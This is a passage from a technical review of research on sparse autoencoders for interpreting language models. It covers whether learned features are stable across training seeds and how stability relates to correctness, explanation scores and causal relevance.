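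Song and colleagues argue that stability is attainable and that researchers should report it as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. Their strongest reason is that people already rely on stability whenever they treat a latent as a well-defined thing to label, steer or remove. They also point to SAEs trained on private data. If a hospital trained an SAE on patient records and published only the dictionary and its explanations, outsiders couldn't check the explanations against the records, but they would have more reason to trust a feature that appeared in several runs.

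In a section on alternative views, Song and colleagues answer four objections:

- **Stability is out of reach.** They cite their average similarity of 0.80 for TopK, and add that even a merely useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.
- **Interpretability can be good enough without it, and insisting on it could stifle exploration.** They accept single runs for exploration, but want a measured level of stability behind claims about causes or safety.
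- **Circuits matter more than individual features.** They reply that a circuit built from features that change between runs is itself suspect.
- **The field will settle on stable methods anyway.** They reply that researchers still under-report instability, and that shared benchmarks would speed things up.

Citing the 0.80 figure doesn't really answer Paulo and Belrose, who had already found that some SAEs agree much more than others. They doubt whether any SAE's features are the model's own, and agreement between runs can't settle that. The other replies don't depend on who is right about this. For example, someone who regards SAE features as merely useful could still accept the proposal to measure their stability.

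### An argument that the list exists

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a true list of features. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most *K* directions from a list of *M*. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough to be identified from their sum, and that the data cover every combination of *K* directions richly enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that any similarly well-behaved dictionary that describes the data exactly with fewer than *M* atoms must use at least 2*K* of them on some input.

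For example, when *K* = 1, each input lies along one of *M* lines. A dictionary with fewer than *M* atoms has no atom for at least one line, so inputs on that line need two atoms.

Real SAEs are probably too small to represent every feature, and they reconstruct their inputs only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that even then, an SAE with suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers the most prevalent features, and that a larger SAE recovers more of them. The proof assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart, with an adjustment for hierarchies. Two runs could therefore share the most prevalent features but differ in the rest.

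They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method whose directions depend heavily on the data, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

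These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents, because a wide SAE can contain a persistent core along with many latents that never recur. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, which is 2% of the widest dictionary.

Prevalence explains the results of the seed experiments less well. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, firing frequency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in similarity between runs. Differences in feature strength could explain some of the rest.

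### When do runs share their errors?

Suppose two runs learn atoms **a** and **b** for the same true feature **f**, and each atom has a cosine similarity of *c* to it. With all vectors of length one,

$$\mathbf{a} = c\,\mathbf{f} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = c\,\mathbf{f} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{v},$$

where **u** and **v** are perpendicular to **f** and give the directions of the two errors. The similarity between the runs is

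$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the last term is close to zero. Two atoms that each have a similarity of 0.9 to the true feature then have a similarity of about 0.81 to each other. If the errors are identical, the two atoms match perfectly, however wrong they are. L1's merged diagonal latent, for example, has a similarity of 1 between runs but only 0.71 to each true feature. It would still count as a recovered feature, because the usual cutoff is 0.7.

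If two runs' best atoms for a feature match poorly, at least one run has the feature wrong. When both atoms have cosine similarity *c* with the true feature, their similarity to each other can't fall below 2*c*² − 1, even if their errors point in opposite directions. This minimum is 0.92 when *c* is 0.98. The bound doesn't apply to spare latents, which is how Song and colleagues could find a GT-MCC of 0.95 alongside a PW-MCC of 0.77.

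Choi and colleagues measured the correlation between agreement and recovery in their 16 synthetic data sets. Across methods and data sets, the similarity of atoms between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with their similarity to the true features. For coefficients, the correlation was 0.99. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.98, so a few extreme cases don't explain the result.

Part of the correlation must come from differences in difficulty, since most methods do well on the easy data sets and badly on the hard ones. A researcher choosing a sparsity rule needs to know whether the more stable design is also the more correct one on the same data. The more stable design was also more correct in the two comparisons described earlier. ReLU+L1 scored higher than TopK on both stability and correctness with 9,216 equally common features, and TopK scored higher on both when feature frequencies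 were most uneven.

Choi and colleagues drew the features independently, so few pairs occurred together often enough for an SAE to merge them. They caution that consistency alone doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features.

Shared errors are more likely when features are correlated. The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used data with an average of 11 active features per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features in every latent. With an L0 of 18, it also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

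In a simpler example with a true L0 of 2, even an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed features together. Its latents included a positive component of features that tended to occur with their own, or a negative component of features that tended not to.

The data determine these correlations, so different seeds would probably produce similar mixtures. This makes the stability gained by lowering *k* somewhat weaker evidence of correctness, because no one has shown whether the additional stable latents are correct features or mixtures shared across seeds.

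### What do explanations add?

Song and colleagues found that closely matched latents get similar explanations, which supports reusing labels between runs. It is weaker evidence that the latents are correct, because two identical merged latents would also fire on the same texts and get the same explanation.

SAE latents can have plausible explanations even when the underlying language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. For the larger Pythia models, a language model given these explanations recognised where a latent fired about as well as it did for the trained network. Accuracy fell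 to near chance in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence.

In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few, a difference that an average explanation score doesn't show.

When Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control with a random GPT-2, the trained model's SAEs had far more stable latents than the random model's over a wide range of matching cutoffs. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a difference that might not have shown up in the explanations.

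This is good evidence that stability depends on something GPT-2 acquires in training, but it doesn't prove that unstable latents are meaningless. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure already present in the text, in which case an SAE could be describing that structure correctly.

The same control should be run with ReLU+L1, since Gerasimov and colleagues describe it only for their main SAE setup, which uses TopK. If many ReLU+L1 latents were still stable on a random GPT-2, some of L1's advantage on trained models would probably come from the penalty and the structure of text rather than from features the model learned.

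### Repeatable, faithful and causally relevant

An SAE is repeatable if other runs learn the same latents. Its reconstructions are faithful if they preserve the activations and the model's predictions. It is causally relevant if changing its latents changes the model's behaviour in the way their labels suggest. An SAE can have one of these properties without another. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on little data reconstructed activations well, although few of their latents matched those of the fully trained version.

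| Evidence | What it tests | What could pass without being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching latents between seeds | repeatability | a merged feature that every run learns |
| Explained variance, or predictions from reconstructions | faithfulness | atoms close to random directions |
| Switching off or editing latents | causal relevance | tilted atoms whose removal breaks a cancellation |
| Explanation scores | whether a label predicts firing | latents from an untrained network |

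*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives reasons to distrust everything in this table except the comparison between seeds. On Gemma-2-2B, it tests SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random initialization. A "frozen decoder" SAE keeps its atoms at their starting directions, and a "frozen encoder" SAE does the same with its encoder rows. In a "soft-frozen decoder" SAE, atoms can move but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions.

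| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Comparing runs with different seeds would reveal the frozen decoder, because with 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, an atom's closest counterpart in another run would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. None of the usual scores reliably distinguishes a trained dictionary from a mostly random one, so this is a stronger argument for Song and colleagues' proposal than any of their replies to objections.

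The work that introduced the soft-frozen test also found that an SAE's loss levels off early, while its atoms are still near their random starting directions. An SAE may therefore reconstruct well by making small adjustments to the starting directions set by its seed, which would explain why seeds matter so much.

Evidence of causal relevance needs similar care. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents worsened GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, but they averaged the effect over ordinary text. A latent for legal citations could strongly affect predictions in court documents and barely change that average.

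ReLU+L1 still suits reusing labels across runs, and TopK still suits accurate reconstruction from few latents. The main risk with L1 is merged features, which training with more seeds won't reveal but changing the data might. If two concepts often occur together in one collection of text, researchers could train a second SAE on text where they mostly occur apart. A latent that exists only because of the overlap should then disappear, while a real feature should remain. Peng and colleagues' comparison of SAEs trained on different text is a broad version of this test.

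When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to steer a model or remove a behaviour, measuring stability and explained variance cannot replace testing the edits themselves, preferably by comparing them with edits made using an SAE with random atoms.

If a sparse autoencoder trained with TopK or an L1 penalty doesn't find a feature, that isn't good evidence that the model lacks it. A TopK run may miss a feature that the next run finds, which at least shows that the first dictionary was incomplete. An L1 penalty can suppress a weak feature in every run, and the omission is then harder to notice because the runs agree.
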